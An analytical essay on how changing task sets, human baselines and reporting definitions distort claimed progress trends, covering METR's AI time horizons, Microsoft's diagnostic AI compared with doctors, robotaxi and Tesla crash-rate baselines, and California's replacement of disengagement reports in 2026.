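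A trend that runs from the older tasks to the new ones includes a change of definition, which can distort the doubling time. Suppose the true doubling time is 131 days, and the new tasks give every model a horizon 1.5 times as long as the old ones would. Comparing an old measurement with a new one made a year later would then give a doubling time of 108 days. If the new tasks instead halved every horizon, the same comparison would give 204 days. Over the 986 days between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the same errors would give 122 and 151 days, so a change of tasks distorts the doubling time much less in a long series.

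Both of those factors are plausible. The January revision changed individual horizons by between −57% and +55%, even though its new tasks came from the same collection as most of the old ones. Horizons for open-ended work could differ by more. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, although it found similar exponential trends in several fields. Adding judgement-heavy tasks to a chart could therefore produce a sudden drop, but without them the chart would cover only the work that is easiest to check.

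Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots of how task length relates to difficulty for AI, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' report has one appendix on such diagnostics and another on how METR estimated difficulty. Both matter more for TH2 than for earlier versions, because few people will ever be timed on tasks that take weeks.

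## Human baselines that change or were weak to begin with

Comparing an AI system that scores 83% on a set of medical cases with doctors requires a baseline, in this case the share of those cases that doctors get right. Many claims divide the AI's result by the baseline, so an error in the baseline distorts them as much as an error of the same proportion in the AI's score. For example, a study that underestimates doctors' accuracy by half doubles the AI's apparent advantage.

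Developers can rerun a model overnight, but testing people is slow and expensive, so a human baseline often rests on a few participants and stays in use for years. In a note for METR on the limits of the time horizon, Thomas Kwa says the team did only as much work as it needed for a sufficiently robust result, because making tasks and timing people on them are both so expensive.

### How long a task takes a person

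The time horizon is measured in the time humans take to complete tasks, so errors in the human times that METR lists for its tasks directly affect the horizon.

People typically make about four attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from the successful attempts. Kwa estimates that an ordinary average would give times about 25% longer. If every task's time increased by that percentage, the trend would reach any given horizon about six weeks earlier, with the same slope.

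Leaving out failed attempts matters more. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in two and three hours, and the other two give up after six. METR's rule gives a length of about 2.4 hours, although half the people had not finished after six. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, would treat each failure as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Kwa agrees that this would lengthen the measured times, but says METR left failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

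The times are also noisy. Alexander Barry estimates in a note for METR that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor is four for the expert estimates that METR uses when it has no timings. Averaging four successful attempts would cut the typical error from a factor of about 2.2 to about 1.5. But METR has timings for only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, so it can't average attempts for the rest.

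This noise inflates the horizons of models that can do the longest tasks, because those tasks are likely to include many whose times came out too high. Barry tried two corrections. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizons change, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. It reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but by only 6% when all models shared one slope. The extrapolation is fragile, and Barry could not rule out a reduction of between zero and 60% for leading models.

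The SIMEX correction for noise in the human times made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5, so this noise may have made the trend slightly too steep. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% would remove about two-thirds of a doubling from the 7.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, which would make the doubling time about 9% longer.

ErnestScribbler took a broader approach in a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026. METR's method treats each human time as exactly known. The reanalysis instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time, with these results:

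| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failures lengthens horizons while correcting for noise shortens them, so the two problems with METR's human times partly offset each other. Correcting only one could produce a less accurate figure than METR's.

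ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks have shorter listed times than they would have had with the people who did the short ones. Correcting for this bias would lengthen the horizons of the newest models most, so progress would have been faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Witkin's critique and METR's reply

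In January 2026, Witkin, who thinks the trend is too steep, argued in *Against the METR graph* that the data on human completion times are so poor that METR's chart supports no meaningful conclusion.

Part of the case against these baselines is about who METR timed and how it paid them. METR recruited 140 people for the HCAST tasks, mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original suite used 286 of their successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and Witkin argues that hourly pay rewards slow work.

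The bonuses make this less clear. Everyone who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest person received a bonus of the full rate times that average. Someone who took 25% longer than average earned an extra 25% of the pay for the average time, but risked losing a speed bonus four times as large. With about three successful people per task, working slowly would be worthwhile only for someone who already had little chance of being the fastest, or whose chance would barely change by slowing down.

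Witkin has better evidence on expertise. Kwa and colleagues describe the people they timed as having relevant domain expertise, but the HCAST paper acknowledges that some tasks matched a person's expertise only loosely. On issues from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its baseliners. If a task that took a baseliner five hours would take a suitable specialist one hour, a "five-hour" horizon greatly overstates an AI's ability to replace specialists.

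Such errors would leave the trend intact if they affected all tasks alike, which is the usual defence, but Witkin argues that they probably do not. A specialist might finish a long task in a fraction of the listed time but could not finish a very short one much faster. Using specialists would then compress the range of task lengths and make AI progress look slower. Witkin adds that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as fixed, so they do not reflect these errors. ErnestScribbler's wider intervals partly account for these errors, but they are based on the spread among METR's recruits and so cannot show how far those recruits differ from other engineers.

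METR did not comment before the article came out. In a note that answers critics in general without naming Witkin, Kwa concedes that top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners. Kwa's main defence is that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grew with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. Kwa stands by the long-run slope but makes no such claim for the exact horizon of any one model.

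METR has found similar trends on benchmarks in other fields. In a comment on the Transformer website, Witkin replied that these have many of the same faults, because annotators guessed many of the task times and AI companies tune their models for all the benchmarks.

Witkin is persuasive about the level of the horizons but overstates the case against the trend. The 5-to-18-fold gap comes from engineers working on code they maintain, so much of it probably reflects familiarity with that code, whereas METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge. Some of Witkin's evidence also points towards faster progress. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead inflates the times for short tasks far more than for long ones. Removing it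 would lower the horizons of early models most and make the trend steeper.

### When the people being compared also fail

METR usually measures time horizons at a fixed success rate, such as 50%, which doesn't account for people failing long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human success rate as the baseline, so that the horizon is the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human participants. On this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

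The new horizon is the point where two fitted curves cross. If people have a 50% horizon h₁ and a slope β₁, and the AI has h₂ and β₂, the curves cross at a task length t given by

log t = (β₂ log h₂ − β₁ log h₁) / (β₂ − β₁)

As the AI's slope approaches the human one, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point can land far beyond the longest task in the suite. One discussion of the method is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a horizon of more than 800,000 years.

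The same discussion estimates that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. The proposal's author accepts that this shows a need for better baselines, but points out that the projected date for matching people moves only from early to late 2026. That stability is not very reassuring when the horizon itself can fall from thousands of centuries to half an hour. The measure also depends heavily on failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its task times because many failed for irrelevant reasons. Human reliability is a reasonable baseline in principle, but METR's data are a poor basis for measuring it.

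### Microsoft's two comparisons with doctors

Two studies of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, show what happens when a baseline improves between publications. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals each finding only on request. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct.

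The human baseline came from 21 generalist doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because they might have found the published cases. They gave 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases, spending an average of about 12 minutes on each, and got 19.9% right. The best doctor got 41% right. MAI-DxO got 79.9% right at moderate cost and 85.5% in a more expensive mode that combined several runs.

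Those AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' figure covers only 56. This probably did not make the AI look better, since AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56. Barring the doctors from using references was a larger problem. Nori et al. acknowledge that doctors normally consult guidelines, textbooks and colleagues, and that generalists would refer many such cases to specialists.

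On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a new version of the study, published in *Science*. MAI-DxO got 83% of the difficult cases right, against 36% for generalists working alone with reference materials (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). According to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*), doctors without references got 22%, and the AI's 83% again covers 304 cases. The report also gives results for a set of emergency cases.

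| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, difficult cases, no references | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2026, difficult cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, difficult cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

Nori and colleagues' abstract described the AI as four times as accurate as the doctors. In 2026, the headline comparison was "more than twice as accurate" (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The 22% figure is an overlap run for the baseline, and it shows that the ratio barely changed under the old conditions. On a logarithmic scale, access to references accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the fall from 4.0 to 2.3, so someone who saw only the two claims might wrongly think that doctors were catching up.

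The 36% is the fairer figure for a generalist at work, although it could be too high if internet access let some doctors find the published cases. Neither study compares the AI with the specialists or teams of doctors who, as Sizov points out, normally handle such cases. Nori and colleagues had already asked whether such a system should be compared with a single doctor or a hospital-like team. A team would presumably do better than 36%, but neither study measured how much better.

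The move from 80% to 83% also doesn't isolate progress in Microsoft's own software, because the 2025 results used OpenAI's o3, while the best 2026 results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Сизов reports that much of the accuracy improvement comes from stronger underlying models, with Microsoft's software adding a further gain.

Microsoft at least described its 2025 participants and their working conditions in detail. Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in their position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) that evaluations often lack such detail. They used research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, then applied it to 115 baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support robust comparisons between people and AI, including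 many claims of "superhuman" performance. Poor documentation may be a bigger problem for tracking trends than weak methods, because later researchers can allow for a known weakness, such as the ban on references, but can't reproduce an undocumented baseline or tell whether a new one differs from it.

### Human crash rates

Self-driving companies need a different sort of baseline, the number of crashes human drivers have per million miles. That number usually comes from police reports, which miss many minor collisions, while a driverless car's sensors can record even light contact. Comparing all of a robotaxi's contacts per mile with police statistics would therefore make the robotaxi look much too dangerous.

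Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo calculate human crash rates in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2024). They count crashes involving passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, exclude roads its service did not use, such as freeways, and divide by the miles people drive there. They then compare crashes of the same severity.

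Comparisons with human drivers can change a lot depending on how severe a crash must be to count. In December 2023, Waymo published a comparison covering 7.1 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. On the same miles, its cars had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, against 4.85 for human drivers, a reduction of 57%. A company that reported one measure in the first year and the other in the next could show a 28-point change in the reduction even if its driving stayed the same.

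The human crash rate also depends on whether it is corrected for unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage do not appear in police records. Waymo uses the 32% estimate in its public safety figures, dividing the police-reported human rate for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. An 80% reduction against the adjusted benchmark would be 71% against the unadjusted one. The adjustment is reasonable, since leaving it out would favour human drivers, but the 32% is a national estimate and the true figure may vary by city.

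Location has a similar effect. Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often per mile than in the rest of the county. So Waymo later reweighted the human data to match where its cars drive, which generally raises the human crash rate and makes Waymo look safer. This is a fairer comparison than a county average, but figures from before and after the change are not comparable unless Waymo recalculates the old ones.

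A more basic objection is that the average human driver sets a low bar, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly addressed this in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* They used insurance claims, which avoid the gaps in police records. In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared only with drivers of recent cars, which have more safety features, the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%. This stricter baseline still included drunk and distracted drivers, and the study was not independent of Waymo.

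Tesla's published comparison has weaker controls. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in use. The US average it gave was one per 702,000 miles, or 9.1 times as many crashes per mile. For Teslas driven without Autopilot, it reported one per 993,000 miles. Using that as the baseline reduces the ratio to 6.4, mostly because it compares Teslas with Teslas.

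Neither baseline covers the same mix of roads as Autopilot. Drivers have mostly used Autopilot on highways, where crashes per mile are less frequent, while the national average covers all roads. Tesla also counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while the US figure comes from police-reported crashes, many of which are too mild to trigger one. Tesla calls its method conservative because it includes crashes up to five seconds after Autopilot switches off. This addresses the suspicion that Autopilot disengages just before impact, but it doesn't correct for the differences in roads or crash definitions.

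In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's earlier crash figures for road type and driver age, and most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over Teslas driven without it disappeared. Goodall had to estimate where people used Autopilot because Tesla had not published enough detail, so the study is better evidence that the raw comparison is unreliable than that Autopilot has no safety benefit.

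In November 2025, Tesla introduced a separate comparison for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles city streets. It reported 5.1 million miles per major collision, against about 699,000 for the US average. The ratio of 7.3 is lower than Autopilot's 9.1, but the product, the mix of roads and the crash categories had all changed, so the difference is weak evidence of any change in the safety of Tesla's software. A human driver also supervises both Tesla systems, so their figures, unlike Waymo's, measure the driver and the software together.

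### When a baseline error changes the slope

Like a revision of the tasks, an error in the baseline changes the slope only if it affects the two ends of a series differently. To test this, an analyst can estimate the error separately at each end. Suppose a time horizon has doubled n times according to the published figures, and that the human times were too long by a factor of a for the tasks near the early model's horizon and b for those near the later model's. The true number of doublings is roughly n − log₂(b/a), and the corrected doubling time is

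D × n / (n − log₂(b/a))

The table applies this to the seven and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The error sizes are assumptions, chosen to match the disputes over METR's task times. The calculation is approximate because METR's curve uses tasks of all lengths.

| Assumed error in human times | Change in doubling time |
|---|---|
| All tasks five times too long | None |
| Long tasks 2.3 times too long, short ones right | 19% longer |
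| Long tasks five times too long, short ones right | 45% longer |
| Short tasks twice too long because of reading time, long ones right | 12% shorter |
| Long tasks a third too short because stronger people did them | 7% shorter |

Witkin's argument about specialists could therefore matter a lot to the trend since GPT-4, but only if the error on long tasks is several times larger than the error on short ones. Kwa's defence is stronger for the whole series. Over a 10,000-fold range, or about 13 doublings, even the fivefold error in the third row would lengthen the doubling time by only 21%. Growth would still be exponential and quite fast in both cases. Timing a few specialists on tasks of every length would narrow the dispute more than collecting more timings from the same pool of people, because those would reduce the noise but preserve any bias.

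The same test works for crash rates, where the usual problem is that the baseline stays fixed while the service changes. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and a robotaxi has 75% fewer on both. At first it drives only on streets, and its published reduction is 75%. A year later, half of its miles are on freeways, and its overall rate has dropped from 1 to 0.625 crashes per million miles. The reduction is now 84% against the old street benchmark, but still 75% against a benchmark with the new mix of roads.

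## Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

Crash rates become informative only after millions of miles, so the first public measure of progress in self-driving cars was how often a person had to take over from the software. In California, every company testing such cars on public roads had to give the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly count of these "disengagements" and the miles its cars had driven. Dividing the miles by the count gives miles per disengagement, which people used unofficially for about a decade to rank the companies. In April 2026, the DMV dropped the requirement and asked for reports of other events instead.

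### The former legal definition

Under California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode for one of these reasons:

- Someone or something detected a failure of the autonomous technology.
- Safe operation required the test driver to switch the mode off and take control immediately.
- In a car without a driver, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the switch.

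The rule applied to every company with a permit to test, with or without a driver in the car. Each yearly report covered December to November and listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. For each disengagement, the company had to describe the cause, give the type of road, and state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it.

The rule never mentioned miles per disengagement, and the data reported under it were not enough to calculate that ratio fairly. Companies reported the type of road for their disengagements but not for their miles, so outsiders could count the disengagements on freeways but could not tell how many miles the cars had driven there.

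The definition also relied on the company's judgement. Suppose a test driver brakes because a cyclist ahead looks unsteady. The car might have slowed by itself a moment later, in which case safe operation did not require the driver to act. Nobody in the car can know this at the time, so the company has to decide afterwards whether the driver's action was required.

Even the California DMV's descriptions of the rule differ. Its announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (February 2026) describes takeovers because of a technology failure "or other concern". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (April 2026) describes the rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The legal text was narrower than either description.

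### Google's first report

Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, shows how much the count depended on interpretation. Its cars drove 424,331 miles in autonomous mode on California's public roads and switched out of that mode many thousands of times. Google reported 341 of these events and left out those it considered routine, such as a driver taking over out of caution or to keep traffic flowing.

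In 272 of the disengagements, the car's software detected a possible fault and handed control to the driver. In the other 69, the driver took over and Google later concluded that safe operation had required it. Google judged whether a takeover was necessary by replaying the situation in a simulator, which predicted what the car and nearby road users would have done without it. In 13 of the 69 cases, the simulated car made contact with another vehicle or an object. Google judged that its car would have been at fault in 10 of those.

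These counts give very different ratios for the same driving:

| Events counted | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| All switches out of autonomous mode | many thousands | 200 at most |
| All reported disengagements | 341 | 1,244 |
| Failures detected by the software | 272 | 1,560 |
| Driver takeovers that Google judged necessary | 69 | 6,150 |
| Takeovers that prevented contact in simulation | 13 | 32,641 |
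| The same, with Google's car at fault | 10 | 42,433 |

There is a good argument for leaving out cautious takeovers. If a company had to report every one, it might encourage its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make testing more dangerous. But the simulator's results depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted, and outsiders could not check those assumptions.

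Google explained its method in the report, but the news coverage focused on the trend. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car’s Computer Got Smarter In 2015* reproduced an article in which Google said the car was getting smarter fast. The evidence was that the cars had handed control to the driver seven times less often in the last quarter of 2015 than in a similar period of 2014. This figure covers only handovers by the software, so making the fault detection less sensitive would reduce handovers even if the car drove no better.

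### From a yearly count to a ranking

Google's project became the company Waymo in December 2016. Waymo's next report gave a total of 635,868 miles. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* counted 124 disengagements for Waymo, or one per 5,128 miles, about four times the distance in the first report. Waymo's *accelerating pace of learning* (2017) presented the state's disengagement report as one indication of progress.

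The improvement was probably real. Most of the miles were driven on ordinary streets in and around Mountain View, a suburban city, so a move to freeways does not explain it. Both reports also came from the same company, which had described its method, although outsiders could not confirm that it applied the method the same way both times.

Comparisons between companies were much less reliable. IEEE Spectrum charted 2,578 disengagements from nine companies in 2016. Waymo had driven more than 95% of the miles and had fewer than 5% of the disengagements, so the other eight companies together averaged at most 14 miles per disengagement. But 1,442 of the disengagements came from the German supplier Bosch, which had driven only 983 miles and described its takeovers as planned tests of the technology. A planned takeover does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong.

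Many readers of the reports wanted to use them to rank companies. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog welcomed a standard reporting form because it "should make comparisons between companies easier". The form standardised the layout, but each company still decided which takeovers had been necessary. In 2026 the California DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 206 miles for 2018 and one per 18,050 miles for 2019, an 88-fold improvement that put it ahead of Waymo in the ranking. The 2019 figure came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. Better software could explain part of the improvement, but the reports did not contain the data needed to separate its effect from that of easier routes or a narrower definition of disengagement.

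Waymo then rejected the metric, saying in early 2020 that disengagements gave no relevant insight into its system and did not distinguish it from competitors. Waymo had an obvious reason to say this, having just lost first place, but the criticism was correct and had been equally correct when Waymo was leading.

### Planned, precautionary and "important" takeovers

Companies used different rules to decide which takeovers to report. Bosch reported planned tests. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, listed many of its 2017 disengagements as precautionary takeovers, for example to address a problem with the car's planning. Google had left out takeovers that it considered merely cautious. Similar takeovers could therefore be counted by Cruise but not by Google. Readers also could not tell from the label whether Cruise was reporting all its precautionary takeovers or only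 some.

In July 2018, partway through a reporting year, Apple changed its own rule to count only "important" disengagements, meaning those that would otherwise have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It had 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one per 2,005 miles. In the earlier months of the reporting year, the rate works out at about one disengagement every third of a mile. For the whole year to November 2018, Apple reported 69,510 disengagements in 79,745 miles, or one every 1.1 miles. Only Uber had a worse ratio.

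The ratio had improved almost 6,000-fold, and nearly all of this must have come from the new definition. Apple disclosed the change, and its new rule was closer to the legal text than its old one. But the yearly total mixed the two definitions, so Apple ranked near the bottom of the table mostly because of how much it had reported before July. In principle, it would have been simple to compare the two definitions on the same data by applying the "important" test to the earlier takeovers too.

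### Two ways to double the ratio

Much smaller changes than Apple's can create a false trend. Suppose a company drives 100,000 miles in each of two years, on the same roads with the same software. Each year, its software detects 10 failures and its drivers take over 40 times. In the first year, the company reports all 50 events. In the second, it runs the driver takeovers through a simulator and reports only the 15 takeovers it considers necessary.

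| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Driver takeovers | 40 | 40 |
| Driver takeovers reported | 40 | 15 |
| Total reported | 50 | 25 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Miles per takeover can also double when a company counts takeovers the same way every year. Suppose another company's cars need one takeover per 1,000 miles on city streets and one per 3,000 miles on freeways. In the first year, the cars drive all of their 100,000 miles on city streets. In the second, they drive three-quarters of their miles on freeways.

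| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Street miles | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Freeway miles | 0 | 75,000 |
| Disengagements on streets | 100 | 25 |
| Disengagements on freeways | 0 | 25 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Here the set of tasks has changed but the definition of a disengagement has not. If both changes happened at once, the ratio would quadruple. The ratio can also fall while a company's software improves, for example when the company has mastered the suburbs and starts testing in a dense city centre.

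California's reports would contain some evidence of the shift to freeways, because half of the second year's disengagements would be listed at freeway locations. They would contain less evidence of the reclassification. Driver takeovers would fall while detected failures stayed level, but this could equally mean that the car had become better at driving and no better at avoiding faults.

### Miles outside the reports

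The California DMV published the final figures in February 2026. Companies with testing permits had driven more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025. This total left out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation. It also left out all driving under deployment permits, which allow companies to run a commercial service.

By then most of the driving was probably in that last category. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Some of these may have been test miles, but the average of about 22 million a year is more than twice the final year's test mileage for all companies combined.

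The exemption shrinks the sample and also changes its makeup. Once a company's service is good enough to sell, its miles leave the series, which leaves testing of newer software, in unfamiliar cities and by less experienced companies. The industry's average could therefore get worse because the best cars are no longer counted. A company could also look better if it moved its most difficult routes to a deployment permit.

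Including driverless test miles can also distort the number of miles per disengagement. According to the California State Assembly, they made up 4.192 million of the final year's 9 million test miles. A test driver cannot take over a car with nobody at the wheel, so its disengagements are a different kind of event. If all the reported disengagements had come from the other 4.8 million miles, dividing the full 9 million by the number of disengagements would give a result 87% higher than the figure for cars with drivers. The reports separated the two permit types, so a careful analyst could avoid this mistake.

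### Help from remote staff

A driverless car that cannot determine how to proceed can request help from a person in an operations centre. California's new rules distinguish a remote driver, who controls the car from a distance, from a remote assistant, who gives it information or advice while the software continues to drive. Because this advice does not switch off autonomous mode, it was not a disengagement under the old definition, however often the car needed it.

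This became a public dispute in November 2023, shortly after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits over a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company employed about 1.5 operations workers per car. Cruise's most recent disengagement report, for the year to November 2022, had listed nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles of testing with a driver. That is one per 96,000 miles, roughly 20,000 to 40,000 times the distance between remote interventions.

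Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the newspaper's figure measured how often cars opened a session with a remote assistant. He said cars often did this before it was clear they needed help, and many sessions ended before the assistant had done anything. Others were quick requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. He said cars were in these sessions 2% to 4% of the time.

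The two descriptions are compatible. At an average speed of 12 miles an hour, a session every 2.5 to 5 miles means one every 12.5 to 25 minutes. If sessions take up 2% to 4% of the time, each lasts between 15 seconds and a minute. The car sounds dependent on people when sessions are reported as "every few miles" but almost independent when they are reported as "2% of the time". Neither figure shows how often the car would have been stuck or unsafe without help. Finding that out would require a record of what the assistant did in each session.

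Staffing figures are even harder to interpret. Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. This ratio is much lower than 1.5 workers per car because it excludes the rest of the operations staff. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were driving and each assistant dealt with one car at a time, sessions could take up at most 2.3% of driving time. If only half were driving, the limit would be 4.7%.

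Waymo's ratio therefore suggests less reliance on remote staff than Cruise's did, but it does not give the number of requests. A company could improve the ratio by making its cars need less help, shortening each session, or letting cars wait longer for an answer. The ratio does not distinguish between these changes, although passengers and other drivers would notice the difference.

### What replaced disengagements in 2026

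The DMV first planned to expand disengagement reporting. A 2024 draft would have made the reports monthly and added reporting for deployment permits. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), supported these changes. Companies objected because, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), they saw little connection between disengagements and safety and preferred more direct measures, such as crash rates compared with those of human drivers. In December 2025 the DMV agreed to remove disengagement reports.

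California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules on 28 April. These rules use several measures instead. For testing with a driver, the main one is a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. California DMV's *Second Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.8* defines the failure as a malfunction that stops the automated system from reliably doing its part of this task "on a sustained basis". For testing without a driver, the nearest equivalent is a "vehicle immobilization".

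| | Former rule | Rules adopted in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable event with a test driver | Autonomous mode ends because of a detected failure, or because safe operation requires the driver to take control immediately | The driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents reliable driving on a sustained basis |
| Reportable event without a driver | Autonomous mode ends because safety requires it | The car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs retrieval or a human driver, on site or remote |
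| Use of simulation | Not mentioned | A simulated outcome cannot excuse a company from reporting a failure |
| Commercial deployment | Exempt | Included |
| Frequency | Yearly | Monthly for testing, quarterly for deployment |

The California DMV gave two main reasons for the change. Disengagements were often discretionary or routine, so they did not necessarily indicate a system failure. The DMV also accepted the industry's argument that disengagements, system failures and immobilizations covered similar situations, and that disengagements had the weakest link to safety.

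The first reason is a sound criticism of the reports companies filed, but a weaker criticism of the old definition, which already excluded takeovers that safety did not require. A clearer rule on which takeovers to include might have solved much of the problem. But the new rules have advantages. They cover commercial services, and they rule out the method Google used in 2015, because California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations".

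Under the new rule, the takeovers most relevant to safety might also go unreported. Suppose every sensor and computer works as designed, but the software misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver brakes to avoid a collision. This was a disengagement under the old rule because safe operation required the driver to act. Under the new rule, the company could argue that a single misjudgement is not a malfunction that prevents reliable driving on a sustained basis.

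The new definition could give a higher or lower count than 341 for Google's 2014–15 driving. Many of the 272 detected faults might have been too brief to qualify, and the 69 driver takeovers would raise the cyclist question. But some of the takeovers that Google had dismissed as routine might have followed a malfunction. The DMV expects the change to reduce reports of events unrelated to safety, so a lower count in the first new reports would be weak evidence of better driving.

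Companies also have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly. Under the December 2025 text, a company applying for a driverless permit, or for a major change to one, had to report its system failures from the previous year.

### Objections to the new measures

San Francisco had the most experience with driverless cars, and its transport agency, SFMTA, made some of the most detailed objections. In June 2025, SFMTA (2025) asked the DMV to keep publishing disengagements and to collect mileage by county and large city, because driving conditions vary widely across the state. After the DMV dropped disengagements, SFMTA (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing them, but called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps more problematic than the old one. It also asked to see the reporting templates that were supposed to define each data field, which the DMV had not released for public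 comment.

The agency also warned that a stopped car waiting for remote help might not count as immobilized. The definition has no time limit, so a company could decide that a car which waited 20 minutes and then drove off had never been unable to continue. The California State Assembly describes a possible test case from December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped in the road during a San Francisco power cut because traffic signals had gone out, but eventually finished their trips. A stop that ended with the car resuming by itself or on a remote assistant's advice, without anyone retrieving or driving it, would probably fall outside the definition even if it had blocked traffic.

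The reports therefore leave out most remote assistance. When a company reports an immobilization, it must record whether remote staff tried to move the car, but the reporting sections do not require it to disclose how often remote assistants help cars that keep going.

A third measure, sudden braking, has a much more objective definition. Companies must report any braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. The California DMV chose that limit because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco has almost no roads with limits that high apart from freeways, so its streets would produce almost no reports. A company that moved its testing from San Francisco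 to faster suburban roads could therefore report more braking events even if its cars drove exactly as before.

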